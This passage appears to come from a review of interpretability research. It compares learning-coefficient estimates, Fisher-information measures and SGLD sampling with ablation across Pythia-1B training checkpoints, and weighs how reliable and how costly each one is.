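If the loss is quadratic, the count should level off at λ as s increases, but in Pythia-1B it kept growing. For s between 10⁴ and 10⁶, the count grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in s, and above that range it grew faster. The curvatures vary continuously, with no gap between constrained and free directions, so a component's λ depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

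Inside this region, λ could detect very little structure beyond the curvature that the Hessian captures. The leading correction for non-quadratic terms typically changed the estimate by only 0.032% at s = 10⁴. At this scale, measuring the Fisher information gives a researcher nearly everything that the λ estimate can provide.

### Comparing the geometry with ablation

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated λ for all 144 components with a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move. They compared the ranking by λ with a ranking by how much ablating each component changed the model's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but it fell to 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets. They hadn't identified the circuit on ordinary text, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable, but such a large fall is discouraging for anyone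 who wants to use λ without first designing a task.

For stage detection it is more important whether the geometry and the ablation effects change together. Ji and colleagues ablated every component at all 154 checkpoints, reserving six of them for choosing settings. They calculated the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and removed the part they could predict from the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table shows the median partial rank correlations between what remained in each measure and in the ablation effects:

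| Measure | Own ablation effect, all components | Own ablation effect, circuit only | Median ablation effect across the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The Fisher trace appears mostly to indicate that something in the model is changing, rather than which component to examine. Its association with a component's own ablation effect was 0.51, and was positive for 97% of the components, but the last column shows that the trace follows the model-wide median almost as closely. The association was also nearly as strong outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it. The trace does carry some component-specific information, since 82% of components matched their own ablation effect better than they typically matched another component's.

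The gain Fisher identifies the right component, but this is nearly true by definition, because ablation sets g to −1 and the gain Fisher measures the effect of a tiny change of the same kind. After Ji and colleagues also adjusted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace's correlation with ablation fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

The most damaging result for stage detection is the 0.09 for the count in circuit components. The count did better in the components outside the circuit, where it reached 0.47. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components mostly grow stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which increases the trace but not the count. If this is typical, λ could miss a mechanism that forms by strengthening something the model already does.

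### Whose change is it?

A change in a component's geometry may not come from its own weights. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some layers from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. For the larger changes in the Fisher trace, they attributed 21% of the change to the component's own weights, 35% to the layers before it and 44% to the rest of the network, mostly the layers after it. Late in training, the trace generally rose even though the changes in the components' own weights would have lowered it.

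This makes it harder to use refined measurements to find a mechanism. Holding the other weights fixed shows how sensitive the model is to one component at one checkpoint, but not whether that component is the one that changed since the previous checkpoint.

Measuring the geometry of one head at a time also misses redundancy between heads, as ablating one head at a time does. Ablating all eight heads in layer 0 together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the individual effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the joint effect.

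Ji and colleagues measured how much scaling one component's output changes the model's response to scaling another's, and found that this correlated weakly with the extra effect of ablating both. The correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for pairs in the circuit on three fresh sets of strings, and about 0.05 for control pairs. The result is consistent, but too weak to identify which heads work together.

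The results also depend on how the researcher scales the weights, a weakness the exact λ doesn't have. Ji and colleagues mostly measured changes relative to the size of the weights at the end of training. On that scale, the Fisher trace of the layer 2 MLP fell from 2.80 at the start of training to 0.51 at the end, but it rose from 0.13 to 0.51 when measured relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint.

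The study covers one training run of one model on one synthetic task. A second set of strings gave almost the same results for a sample of 33 components, so the choice of strings probably doesn't explain the weak results for λ. The more important limit is that Pythia-1B learned the task gradually, with no sharp transition to detect, so those results may not apply to mechanisms that form abruptly, such as induction heads.

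### Samples that no longer behave like the model

Ji and colleagues also ran plain SGLD on every component at every checkpoint and found that it moved each weight by several times its typical size. The sampled models no longer made the checkpoint's predictions. Ji and colleagues report that the same happens with standard settings.

The settings of their sweep show how this can happen. For a single head, each chain took 160 steps of size 0.000025, so the random noise alone would move each weight by about √(160 × 0.000025) = 0.063. The pull back towards the checkpoint, with γ = 0.012, would undo about 0.002% of a displacement over the whole run. The distance the samples moved therefore depended mainly on the step size and the length of the run.

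Ji and colleagues found that a pull strong enough to preserve the model's predictions left the loss with almost no influence on where the sampler went. The estimate then measures how much random noise in the weights raises the loss on average, which is a multiple of the Fisher trace.

Ji and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear predictor, to read from the model's activations how far back the most recent unclosed bracket was. The probe worked much better later in training, and the SGLD estimates followed this improvement despite the wide-ranging samples. The typical correlation was about 0.7 for the values themselves, but only about 0.05 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. The estimates therefore shared the long-term trend but couldn't have shown when the model acquired the information.

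The samplers also hadn't settled, since the average loss was still rising during the final 60 steps in about 90% of cases. Estimates from those steps alone were typically 1.9 times as large as estimates from the whole run, although the components stayed in nearly the same order. Comparing components within one such study is therefore safer than comparing absolute values between studies.

These findings cast doubt on earlier large-scale estimates but don't refute them. Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioning and a much stronger pull, so their samples may have stayed closer to the model. But with γ = 300, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain could still spread by about 1/√300 = 0.058, roughly the distance calculated above. Whether it spreads that far in 100 steps depends on the preconditioning.

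If their samples did leave the region, the straight-line relationship with compression could mean that two measures of robustness to large changes agree. Rounding the weights until the loss rises by 0.5 nats is also a large change, well outside the limits that Ji and colleagues set. Such agreement would be useful for compression, but it would be little evidence about the geometry close to the checkpoint.

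The results for the two-layer language model are better supported, because Wang and colleagues used ablation and path patching to check what they inferred about individual heads from the refined λ. For larger models, researchers could report how much the sampled models' predictions differ from the checkpoint's. This takes little extra computation, since the sampler already runs each of those models on data.

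### The cost of simpler signals

Ji and colleagues' protocol allows a rough comparison of cost. The table gives the computation for one component at one checkpoint, using all 128 test strings:

| Measurement | Main computation |
|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 forward pass |
| Gain Fisher | 4 forward passes |
| Fisher trace | 64 products of the Fisher matrix with a vector |
| Large-temperature count | 128 such products |

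Each product takes several times as much computation as a forward pass. For someone who already has a task in mind, ablation takes the least computation of any measurement in the table, and it is the measurement the others are meant to predict. The gain Fisher has the advantage of not requiring the researcher to choose a replacement for the component's output.

SGLD doesn't necessarily take more computation than the Fisher trace. For each head, Ji and colleagues ran two chains of 160 steps on batches of eight strings, which equals 20 forward and backward passes over the full set. But researchers can estimate the Fisher trace with much less computation than these 64 products. If they sample the next tokens from the model's own predictions, the expected squared gradient equals the sum of the curvatures. One backward pass then gives a noisy estimate for all 144 components, while SGLD requires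 a separate run for each.

Sampling methods are still feasible in larger models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet's *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used them to measure susceptibilities in a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers. Detecting stages is more expensive because it requires measurements at many checkpoints. At Baker and colleagues' price of about $5,000 to measure every head of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model once, measuring them at 20 checkpoints would cost about $100,000. Ablating the same heads on a chosen task would take one forward pass over the test set per head at each checkpoint.
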